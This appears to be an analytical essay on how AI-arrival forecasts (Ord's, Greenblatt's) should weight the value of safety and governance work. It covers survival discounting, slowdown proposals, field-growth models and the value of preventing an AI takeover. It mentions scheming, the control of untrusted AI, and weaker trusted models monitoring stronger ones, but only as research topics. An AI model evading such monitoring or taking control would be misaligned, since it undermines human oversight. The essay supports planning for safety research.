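Suppose a team can put rules for monitoring today's models into force within six months, and that the rules will be useless if transformative AI arrives more than five years from now. The rules keep 18% of their full value on Ord's figures and 44% on Greenblatt's. If the team takes six months longer, they lose about 12% of their remaining value on either forecast. A project that never expires would lose only 2% from the same delay on Ord's figures and 6% on Greenblatt's. Someone with long timelines therefore has less reason to work on the monitoring rules, but still has good reason to finish them quickly if they take them on.

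### Adoption, and benefits that build up

The t in these formulas is the payoff date, which often comes well after the researchers finish. If t is instead the date when they finish, the formula needs the time for adoption as well:

expected value = S(t + lag) × v

Ord's five years already include the lag. An author who expected to deliver the manuscript in three years and mistakenly used that date would value the book at S(3) instead of S(5). On Greenblatt's figures, that is 0.69 instead of 0.5, an overestimate of 38%. On Ord's figures, the overestimate is about 9%.

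A month saved in adoption is worth exactly as much as a month saved in research, though researchers tend to think of speed as finishing the research sooner. Suppose a team spends an extra month with the engineers who will use its method, and this cuts the time they need to adopt it by six months. The research finishes a month later, but the payoff comes five months earlier. By Greenblatt's figures, this adds about 7% to the value of a project due to pay off in five years.

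The discount also depends on which event makes the work useless, since some work stays useful after the forecast milestone. A book on how to share the wealth that AI creates, for example, might still be useful for a year after AI fully automates AI research. If the book took five years to have an effect, it would keep S(4), or 59%, of its value on Greenblatt's figures.

Some projects do a little good every year instead of all their good at one moment. If b(t) is the benefit in year t, and the benefits stop when AI arrives,

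expected value = the sum, over all years t, of S(t) × b(t)

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* applies this idea to donors who support global health or animal welfare. It compares fast interventions, such as pain relief, which do all their good within a year, with slow ones, such as better schooling or an animal welfare law, which help for many years. In one example, the best fast interventions do five times as much good as the slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run if one ignores AI.

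As a rough calculation, suppose the fast intervention does 5 units of good at once. The slow one does 1 unit a year at first and its effect fades by 5% a year, so it would do 1 / 0.05 = 20 units in total if AI never came. A constant arrival rate of 4.5% a year reduces the total to 1 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 10.5. On Greenblatt's figures, if the later rate of 16% continued indefinitely, the total would be about 5.2, which makes the slow intervention almost equal to the fast one instead of four times as good.

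One commenter thought it close to parody for such a donor, convinced that AGI is near, to rush money into quick welfare gains instead of helping the world prepare. That is a fair objection to the donor's choice of cause, but a charity committed to global health still has to choose between fast and slow projects.

### Other reasons to discount the future

Weighting a benefit by S(t) accounts only for the chance that it comes too late, so a benefit in five years counts in full if it happens. This differs from impatience, or what economists call *pure time preference*, which treats a benefit as less important merely because it comes later. If Ord learned that transformative AI could not arrive before 2040, his five-year book would be certain to be in time and the discount would disappear. An impatient person who took 3% a year off all future benefits would still value the book at only 86% of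 its full worth.

Another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, could also prevent the work from paying off. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, keep this risk separate from AI timelines. Their model of how fast funders should spend includes a discount rate for catastrophes unrelated to AGI, and for other factors that would make the research useless. They normally set it at 2% a year. If C(t) is the chance of getting to the payoff date without such a catastrophe, and the two risks are independent,

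expected value = S(t) × C(t) × v

At 2% a year, C(5) is about 0.9, so the book keeps about 72% of its value on Ord's figures and 45% on Greenblatt's. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% much too high for risks other than AI. At 0.5%, the lowest rate Cook and Corlouer test, C(5) is 0.975 and makes little difference.

Keeping the risks separate also makes it harder to discount twice for the same one. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* recommends that donors use an "AGI implied discount rate" when comparing slow interventions. This is another way to express S(t), so a planner should use only one of the two. Someone who multiplies the value of Ord's book by 0.8 because AI may come first, and then takes off 4.5% a year for the same reason, ends up with a multiplier of 0.64. They will require a five-year project to be 1.56 times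 as good as an immediate one, instead of 1.25 times, and will wrongly reject any project in between.

### How a slowdown changes the value of slow research

A deliberate slowdown of AI development gives slow projects more time. If it moves every possible arrival date back by d years, the survival probability at time t becomes S(t − d). After a one-year slowdown, a five-year project is as likely to finish in time as a four-year project was before. This raises the project's expected value from 80% to 84% of its full value on Ord's figures, an increase of about 5%, and from 50% to 59% on Greenblatt's, an increase of about 18%.

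The whole gain comes from worlds where AI would otherwise have arrived in the fifth year. A slowdown that began in three years would therefore help the book as much as one that began tomorrow, provided it still delayed AI by a full year. A project due to pay off in two years would benefit only if the slowdown began much sooner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wants the time mainly for safety research. He thinks a delay made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models are excellent to study. The delay would also help people whose work has nothing to do with today's models. Two extra years would raise the value of a five-year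 project by about 9% on Ord's figures and 38% on Greenblatt's.

Quick projects gain much less from a slowdown, because they were already likely to be in time. Work that pays off in six months would gain about 2% on Ord's figures and 6% on Greenblatt's from any slowdown long enough to make it very likely to arrive before AI. Expecting a slowdown is therefore a reason to take on slower projects. On Greenblatt's figures, a five-year project has to be twice as good as an immediate one to be worth choosing, and a one-year slowdown reduces that to 1.7 times.

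The measures now under discussion would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits on 30 November, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain.

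A two-month delay would add about 3% to the value of a five-year project on Greenblatt's figures for the automation of AI research. It would add 1% to 2% on the forecast for the white-collar milestone, which is closer to Ord's threshold. Anthropic has so far promised only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Lifland expects that this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The value of a five-year project would then rise by less than 1% on either forecast.

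Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Even if every generation arrived 14 days late, the total delay would be 12 weeks, which adds about 4% to the value of a five-year project on Greenblatt's figures. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and probably an agreement with China. A slowdown of five years or more, starting now, would ensure that a five-year project finished in time, making the project worth 25% more on Ord's figures and twice as much on Greenblatt's.

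A slowdown would make slow research more valuable, but that alone does not justify one, because it would also delay any benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026) weighs the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* from the standpoint of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and suggests, based on his models, that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

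Someone choosing a project can take the politics as given and average over the possible outcomes. Suppose Greenblatt's 50% assumed no slowdown, and a planner thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays AI by two years. If that delay would raise a five-year project's chance of finishing in time to 69%, its overall chance would be 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.69, or about 55%. If Greenblatt's estimate already allowed for a slowdown, the chance would still be 50%, and adjusting it would count the extra time twice.

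## How the amount of work by others changes the value of yours

So far we have assumed that a piece of work has the same value, v, in every world where it is finished in time, but this is rarely true of research. An extra researcher usually matters less if thousands of others have already worked on the problem, and others have more time to work on it if advanced AI comes late. If a five-year project has an 80% chance of being finished in time, but other people's work makes it half as useful by then, its expected value is 40% of v.

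The *neglectedness* of a problem is how little work others will have done on it by the time the world needs a solution. It is a large part of a world's *leverage*, or how much good a unit of work does there, leaving aside how probable the world is. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives neglectedness as the first reason for acting on early worlds, because fewer people will get the chance to work on safety in them and each person will therefore contribute more.

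The best-known attempt to quantify this effect is *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. It compares the value of an extra unit of safety work aimed at early AI with the value of one aimed at late AI. The result depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as the total grows.

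### Why extra work is worth less when there is more of it

Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down exactly what humans value. Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models such a problem as one that people solve only when their total work on it reaches an unknown threshold.

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. There are four steps, so each has a 25% chance. The first 1,000 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, and the next 25 percentage points take another 9,000. If the range runs from x to y, and r is the total work,

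chance of success = ln(r/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance grows with the logarithm of total work, so every doubling adds the same amount, here about 7.5 percentage points. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more unit:

extra chance of success = 1 / (r × ln(y/x))

In the example, one more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 1 in 9,200 if others supply 1,000, and by only 1 in 92,000 if they supply 10,000.

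The total r includes the work that people do after you. Your year of work changes the outcome only if the threshold is just above the amount of work everyone else will have done by the time AI arrives. If the threshold is lower, they will succeed without you, and if it is much higher, you will all fail.

If we model ignorance with a Pareto distribution instead, the value of an extra unit is still proportional to 1/r. In another essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt turns from a single problem to a whole research field with many problems to solve.

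The 1/r rule fails if people know something about how hard the problem is. Suppose a safety method needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine engineering on top of an unknown amount of research. If an early world will supply only 500, an extra year there does no good, although the rule gives it a very high value. Or suppose a slow method is certain to work after 100,000 researcher-years. If a late world will supply more than that, your extra year is not needed. If the problem might be impossible, the value of working on it also has to be multiplied by the chance that it can be solved.

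### The first model

Cotton-Barratt defined early worlds as those where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, that is by 2035, and late worlds as those where it arrives in the following 50. The first model assumes that your work has no effect on how much other people do. The value of a unit of work is then the probability of the world it is for, times how well present work is aimed at that world (n), divided by the total work the problem will receive there (r). Dividing the early value by the late one gives

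early value / late value = P(early)/P(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

The middle ratio accounts for *nearsightedness*, the loss of value from working on a problem so far off that we can't yet tell what will help. The constant ln(y/x) drops out if we assume it is similar for both problems, though it could matter a little. If the difficulty of the late problem might span six factors of ten and that of the early one only three, the value of early work would double relative to late work.

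Cotton-Barratt then asked colleagues at the institute for their estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How well present work is aimed, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work aimed at an early world therefore came out about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though the early world was less than a quarter as likely.

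These estimates leave the answer very uncertain. Multiplying the three lowest gives about 0.12, which would make late-world work eight times as valuable as early-world work. Multiplying the three highest gives 153, which would make early-world work 153 times as valuable as late-world work. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

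The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If you keep the median for probability and try every pairing of the other two sets of answers, early work is worth more in 19 of the 25 cases. In five of the six exceptions, the late world receives only 1.4 times as much work as the early one. The result therefore depends mainly on whether a late world would bring much more work. With the other two answers at their medians, early work is worth more if the late total is more than about three times the early one.

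The result also depends heavily on the logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the chance of success grew with the square root of total work, r, the value of an extra unit would be proportional to 1/√r. The tenfold difference in total work would then change that value only about threefold, and the advantage of early work would shrink from 3.3 to 1.04.

### The same calculation with today's probabilities

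The probabilities reflect views from 2015, when Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought a late arrival much more likely. The table replaces them with Ord's forecast for transformative AI and Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research. *Timelines to what?* gives Greenblatt's forecast as a 50% chance by March 2031. The table counts any later arrival as late.

| Forecast | Cut-off between early and late | P(early)/P(late) | Early value / late value | Late total needed for early work to win |
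|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI median, 2015 | 2035 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 3 times the early total |
| Ord | 2031 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt | March 2031 | 1 | 15 | 0.7 times |

This is only an illustration, because the other two ratios are still the 2015 medians, and the researchers who supplied them were thinking of longer periods. Ord's result is close to the old one because his early period lasts five years instead of twenty. On Greenblatt's forecast, early-world work is worth more even if no additional work is done in late worlds, provided that present work is still aimed 1.5 times better at early AI than at late AI.

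### How fast the field has grown

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, and their number had been growing by about 20% to 30% a year. Published research has grown much faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort almost 70,000 papers from ten leading conferences, and counted 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

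The count uses a narrow definition of safety, which leaves out general work on making AI reliable. It also leaves out work published outside these conferences, so some of the rise may come from researchers who used to post their work elsewhere. The rise can't continue at this pace for long. The share grew by 60% between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate every paper at these conferences would be about safety within six years.

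Money and membership have grown more slowly. Cook and Corlouer cite an estimate that funding in effective altruism, the movement behind much early AI safety work, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. One of the two funders they name as examples, the FTX Foundation, collapsed later in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the growth of the movement as a whole at 10% to 25% a year, and describes similar growth over the next 10 to 20 years as not implausible.

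The table applies these rates to an early world where AI arrives in 2031 and a late one where it arrives in 2046. If total work grows at a constant rate g, the extra fifteen years multiply it by (1 + g)^15. The last column uses Ord's probabilities and keeps the value of 1.5 for how well the work is aimed.

| Growth in total work per year | Total by 2046, relative to 2031 | Early value / late value |
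|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.8 times | 1.0 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 1.6 |
| 25% | 28 times | 11 |
| 37% | 112 times | 42 |

Early-world work is worth more than late-world work if the AI safety field grows faster than about 7% a year. The FHI researchers' median estimate was a tenfold difference between two periods whose midpoints were 35 years apart, which implied growth of slightly under 7% a year. That estimate now looks low, because the field has grown much faster since. Growth could still level off, though. At 25% a year, about 95,000 people would work on AI safety in 2045, which is possible if governments come to treat it as a major problem, but not something to count on.

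The growth of a whole field can also be a poor guide to the total work on one problem within it. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted, 72% are about interpretability (finding out how a model works inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 deal with scheming and deception, the control of untrusted AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The true share is probably higher, because companies and nonprofits publish a good deal on these subjects elsewhere. But someone choosing among them needs an estimate of the work on each subject, and the number of people who describe their job as AI safety could be a very bad substitute.

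### When work today makes the field grow

Cotton-Barratt did not believe that present work leaves the amount of future work unchanged. A second model assumes instead that total work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts more. In this model, adding 1% to the work done so far makes the total 1% higher permanently.

With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether the field ends up with 1,000 researcher-years or a million. The final size of the field therefore drops out of the comparison. What counts is the percentage that your unit adds now, which depends on past work, h:

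early value / late value = P(early)/P(late) × h(late)/h(early)

Five FHI researchers estimated the ratio of past work at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median is 3, so the formula gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late-world work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-world work.

Suppose, using invented totals that fit the medians, that people have done 100 researcher-years of work for early worlds and 300 for late ones, and that these totals will reach 1,000 and 10,000 by the time AI arrives. In the first model, one more researcher-year adds 0.1% to the early total and 0.01% to the late one, a tenfold difference. In the second, it adds 1% and 0.33%, and those percentages persist, so the difference is only threefold. Late worlds are about 4.5 times as likely, which outweighs early work's threefold advantage in the second model but not its tenfold advantage in the first.

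The answer reverses because of the assumption that each unit of work keeps attracting more until AI arrives. In these figures, one year of work eventually becomes 10 years in an early world and 33 in a late one. Most real work lies between the two models. If you start from the first model's factor of 3.3, late-world work is worth more only if each unit eventually attracts more than 3.3 times as much further work as a unit aimed at early worlds. A course that trains future teachers of AI safety might do that, but a technical result that nobody builds on will not. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people who work on late worlds should spend much of their effort on attracting attention and more work.

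Each model has some historical support. Hundreds of people now work on AI governance, partly because Allan Dafoe and a few others started the field. But the number of safety papers rose sharply only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People who entered the field because the technology had become impressive would probably have come anyway, so earlier researchers can't take much credit for them. The second model also assumes that growth never levels off. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption unrealistic, and it favours late-world work.

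The ratio of past work may also have changed since 2015. The FHI median implied that people had done three times as much for late worlds as for early ones. Much of today's research concerns existing language models, and Silva found that only 1.7% of safety papers are on agent foundations, a theoretical subject that depends much less on current designs. Suppose people have now done three times as much for early worlds as for late ones. On Ord's probabilities, the second model then gives 0.25 × 1/3, so work that builds up a late-world field is 12 times as valuable as the equivalent work for early worlds. On Greenblatt's probabilities, it is three times as valuable. The three-to-one figure is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the actual ratio. But the case for late worlds is much stronger than under the first model for a newcomer whose main contribution would be to start something that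 others continue.

Both models assume that each kind of work helps in only one world, although much research would help in either. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at early worlds to be fairly useful in late ones too, and work aimed at late worlds to be less useful in early ones. Suppose early-world work is half as valuable as late-world work if AI comes late, and late-world work is a fifth as valuable as early-world work if AI comes early. In the first model, the early option is then worth 3.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 and the late option 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.66, so the ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.3. The gap narrows even though a larger fraction carries over from early-world work, because late-world work gains 0.66 and early-world work gains only 0.5. In the second model, the same overlap makes the two options almost equal.

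### When nobody knows how large the field will be

The number of people working on AI safety in the 2040s could range from a few hundred to a large share of all scientists. Dividing by the average of these possible totals makes late-world work look much less valuable than it is.

Suppose a late field is equally likely to do 10,000 times as much work as an early one or exactly the same amount. In a late world, your work would lose almost all its value in the first case and none in the second, so on average it would lose about half. Using the average ratio of late work to early work, about 5,000, would wrongly suggest that it loses almost all its value. If r is that ratio, the formula should use the average of 1/r, which is always at least as large as 1 divided by the average of r. Cotton-Barratt mentions this in passing, but the calculation with the medians leaves it out.

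Uncertainty about how much work others will do changes the main result considerably. If the five FHI estimates of r(late)/r(early) are treated as equally likely values of one uncertain number, the average of their reciprocals is about 0.22. A late field known to be 4.6 times as large as the early one would give the same figure. On Ord's probabilities, the advantage of early-world work then falls from 3.3 to about 1.5. The low estimate of 1.4 causes most of the drop. Uncertainty about growth rates works the same way. An even chance that total work grows by 5% or by 25% a year until 2046 has the same effect as a late total 3.9 times the early one, although the two rates taken separately give ratios of 2.1 and 28.

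Uncertainty about how much work others will do in early worlds raises the value of early-world work for the same reason, but the effect is smaller because a field's output is easier to predict over five years than over twenty.

Late-world work is therefore valuable mostly because the field may not grow. In the example with the 10,000-fold difference, practically all its expected value comes from the half of cases where the field stays small. People who do such work should choose something that a small, poorly funded group could use in 2045. A research agenda that needs thousands of people would be useful mainly in worlds that already have plenty of researchers.

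### People, money and rough weights

The models count money and labour together as "resources", but the two may not be equally scarce. Researchers at Forethought expect that if advanced AI comes early, people will be scarce and money comparatively plentiful, partly because funders' investments in AI companies would have done well. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be little time to start organisations or train researchers, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. If advanced AI arrives around 2035, funders could expand more gradually and might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research. The researchers conclude that people who can already do the work should lean towards work that is useful if AI comes early, while funders should give more weight to arrival around 2035. This seems right, so a researcher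 and a donor can reasonably aim at different dates even if they agree on every probability.

Someone who finds these ratios too uncertain to estimate one by one can instead choose a rough weight for each period. *Timelines to what?* gives work three times as much leverage before 2029 as between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much after 2036 as in that middle period. These weights already include both neglectedness and how well people can aim their work, so multiplying by either again would double-count it. The highest weight is nine times the lowest, compared with fifteen times for the FHI medians. The weights are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and *Timelines to what?* says they may be completely wrong.

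Applied to Greenblatt's view of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, the weights have a large effect.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the least to the most important of the four. If the first and last weights were 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, the shares would be about 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, and no period would stand out. An unusually good opportunity in one period would then be better than an ordinary one in another. Cotton-Barratt drew a similar lesson from the two models, in which the values of early and late work differ by at most a factor of a few at the medians. That gap is no larger than the difference between a person's best project and their second best.

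## How risk and the worth of success differ between early and late worlds

Many people who worry about advanced AI think it will be more dangerous if it comes early. Some conclude that safety work should aim at early worlds, because the danger is greatest there. Others think early worlds are almost hopeless and conclude that the work should aim at late ones. Both groups may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates of the risk.

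### The success curve

The *odds* of success are the chance that things go well divided by the chance that they go badly, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes how the log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can be very important. Cutting the risk of failure from 51% to 50% raises the odds of success by about 4%, while cutting it from 2% to 1% roughly doubles them.

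Suppose researchers will solve a safety problem only if their work reaches some unknown standard. If our uncertainty about the standard has a particular bell shape, the logistic distribution, each unit of progress raises the log odds of success by the same amount. An optimist and a pessimist can then agree about how much progress a result represents, even if the pessimist thinks researchers have much further to go. They will still disagree about how much the result improves the chance of success. That chance follows an S-shaped *success curve*, which is nearly flat where failure is almost certain, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again where success is almost certain. If P is the chance of success, then for small changes

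change in P = P × (1 − P) × change in log odds

The table shows what happens when a breakthrough doubles the odds of success.

| Risk before | Risk after | Fall in risk, percentage points | P × (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 12.4 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 0.05 |

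One researcher will move the odds far less than this, so the last column is the better guide for an individual.

An optimist and a pessimist can agree that early worlds are riskier but disagree about where the same amount of progress does more good. If the optimist puts the risk of disaster at 30% in early worlds and 5% in late ones, P(1 − P) is 0.21 in early worlds and 0.0475 in late ones, so the same progress does about 4 times as much good in an early world. If the pessimist puts the risks at 99% and 80%, the values are 0.0099 and 0.16, so the same progress does about 16 times as much good in a late world.

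A simple rule tells you which side you are on. If the risk is a in early worlds and b in late ones, the difference in effect is proportional to

a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b)

When early worlds are riskier, progress matters more in them exactly when the early and late risks add up to less than 100%. For example, risks of 60% early and 30% late slightly favour early-world work, while risks of 70% early and 40% late slightly favour late-world work.

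People often judge where progress would do the most good by asking where most disasters, or most successes, happen. Given Toby Ord's 1 in 5 chance of an early world, the optimist expects 60% of disasters to happen in early worlds, and the pessimist expects 99% of successes to happen in late ones. Counting disasters works when the risk is small, because P(1 − P) is then close to the risk itself. Counting successes works when success is unlikely, because P(1 − P) is then close to the chance of success. Neither method works between these extremes. If the risk is 60% in early worlds and 30% in late ones, early worlds contain a third of disasters and an eighth of successes, but account for about 22% of the good that progress could do.

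These ratios still need to be weighted by how likely each world is. With Ord's probabilities, the advantage the optimist sees in early-world work almost disappears, falling from 4.4 to 1.1, and the advantage the pessimist sees in late-world work grows to about 65. With Ryan Greenblatt's even odds, the ratios don't change.

Neglectedness can also change these ratios. If moving the log odds by a given amount takes a fixed percentage increase in total work, a researcher-year moves them ten times as far in a world with a tenth of the work. If the early world is the one with a tenth of the work, the optimist's ratio rises from 4.4 to 44, and the pessimist's late-world advantage shrinks from 16 to 1.6. A pessimist therefore can't dismiss early worlds just because success there is unlikely.

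### Safeguards and requirements

Some work doesn't fit the success curve. Suppose a disaster happens only if several independent safeguards all fail. A project that makes one of them fail 10% less often cuts the total risk by a tenth, so its benefit is proportional to the risk. If success instead requires several things to all go right, a project that makes one of them 10% more likely raises the chance of success by a tenth, so its benefit is proportional to that chance.

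| How the work helps | Risks of 30% early, 5% late | Risks of 99% early, 80% late |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the log odds by a fixed amount | Early-world work 4.4 times as effective | Late-world work 16 times |
| Improves one of several safeguards | Early-world work 6 times | Early-world work 1.2 times |
| Improves one of several requirements | Late-world work 1.4 times | Late-world work 20 times |

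An optimist working on a treaty that will fail unless three other conditions hold may therefore have reason to aim at late worlds, and a pessimist building a last line of defence may have reason to aim at early ones. The success curve is a reasonable default for general research, which can help in many ways, but someone with a specific project should first work out how that project would prevent a disaster.

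In a research note that Forethought published in January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor say early worlds are probably riskier, though this premise is also open to question. If AI comes late, they expect that more people will have worked on the danger and that science will have advanced further. They also expect capabilities to grow more slowly in that case once AI automates its own research. Slower growth would help because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, which is harder when the gap between them is large.

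Their main reason for doubt is that current AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing before their developers train them to behave well, so they already have a good grasp of human values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would be much harder to teach. If advanced AI comes soon, developers will probably build it by today's methods, while a late system might be built by less safe ones. If this argument persuaded someone to put the risk at 20% in both early and late worlds, the success curve would give them no reason to prefer either.

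### Greenblatt's case for early worlds

In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt argues that most people, or at least most labour weighted by quality, should focus on early worlds. He thinks this partly because he gives early arrival a high probability, and partly because he thinks early worlds offer more leverage even setting aside how neglected they are.

He expects people to aim their work better if the world has changed less. Ord describes how much could change by 2035. A financial crash might have bankrupted today's leading AI companies, and American export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry. China might have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. Unemployment might be above 10%, and the public might support regulation that no politician would propose now. Ord concludes that planners should be less attached to projects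 that depend on the details of today's world. Following this advice helps with the problem, but it also rules out many of the most concrete projects.

Greenblatt also thinks that early worlds are riskier and that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He says this depends on his views about the level of risk and about which projects are best. Given the success curve, someone who agreed with him on everything else but put the risk at 99% in early worlds and 80% in late ones would conclude that late worlds offer more leverage.

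Another of Greenblatt's reasons is that people think more concretely about things that are close, which he expects to reduce several kinds of bias. For example, a team writing monitoring rules for a model already in use can test them next week and discover that they don't work, while a team designing rules for 2045 can go on believing in them for years. Greenblatt doesn't estimate the size of this benefit, and adding it separately would double-count it if your estimate of how well people can aim their work already includes it.

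His last reason is that early-world work carries over fairly well to late worlds and seldom does much harm there, while late-world work carries over less well to early worlds. This limits how much someone can lose by choosing early-world work. If early-world work would have a fraction c of the value of late-world work when AI comes late, then late-world work can never be more than 1/c times as valuable overall, whatever the probabilities or risks. For example, if c is a half, someone who chooses early-world work does at least half as much good as they would have done by choosing late-world work.

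On the pessimist's figures, with even odds of early and late arrival, late-world work is 16 times as valuable as early-world work if nothing carries over. If, as before, early-world work keeps half its value in a late world and late-world work keeps a fifth of its value in an early one, the ratio falls to 1.8. The pessimist should still choose late-world work, but an unusually good early-world project could easily be better. Without any other advantage, early-world work would have to keep about 95% of its value in a late world before the pessimist should choose it instead.

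The claim that early-world work does little harm in late worlds is weaker. One reader of Greenblatt's comment pointed out that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify building the most advanced systems themselves, which speeds everyone up. Greenblatt does say that people who focus on early worlds should consider the possible damage in late ones. Ord similarly worries that if people concerned about AI risk spend years warning of an imminent transformation and it doesn't come, governments may ignore them in 2035. He therefore recommends being less willing to make claims that would look discredited in a late world, or to compromise one's values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. An engineer who tests today's models has little effect on anyone's credibility, but lost credibility could be the largest harm from a public campaign.

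The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that perhaps a large share of all work should go into making the future better if humanity keeps control, rather than into preventing AI from taking over, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He currently disagrees with both claims but is very uncertain.

### What preventing a takeover is worth

MacAskill and Taylor compare these two kinds of work. They measure the future on a scale from 0, its value if AI takes over, to 1, the best future that humanity could achieve. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of their note, gives the formula:

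gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript b marks each quantity without the work, and the subscript x marks it with the work.

Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.8 and the future would then be worth 0.25. A project that raises the chance to 0.82 gains 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. A project that instead raises the value of the future to 0.26 gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future that follows is likely to be poor, and improving the future is worth less if a takeover is likely.

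MacAskill and Taylor then ask how good the future would be if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 and did not take over. They assume, as a strong simplification, that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity will miss these if any of four things goes wrong. Fewer than 20 people might gain control of nearly all the world's resources. A war or an engineered pandemic might wreck civilisation. The people with power might all have values so poor that even careful thought would not lead them to a good future. Or they might start with good values but fix their views too early, fall for corrupting ideas, or fail to reach bargains with people who want different things. The table gives each author's estimate of the chance that humanity avoids each failure, assuming it has avoided those above it.

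| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
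| Total as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's total for 2045 appears to be wrong, because the four factors multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. With the published total, a 2035 future is 1.93 times as valuable as a 2045 one, and the correction reduces that to 1.75. The small discrepancy in MacAskill's figures is probably due to rounding. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates, although 2027 and 2045 are almost equal on MacAskill's figures.

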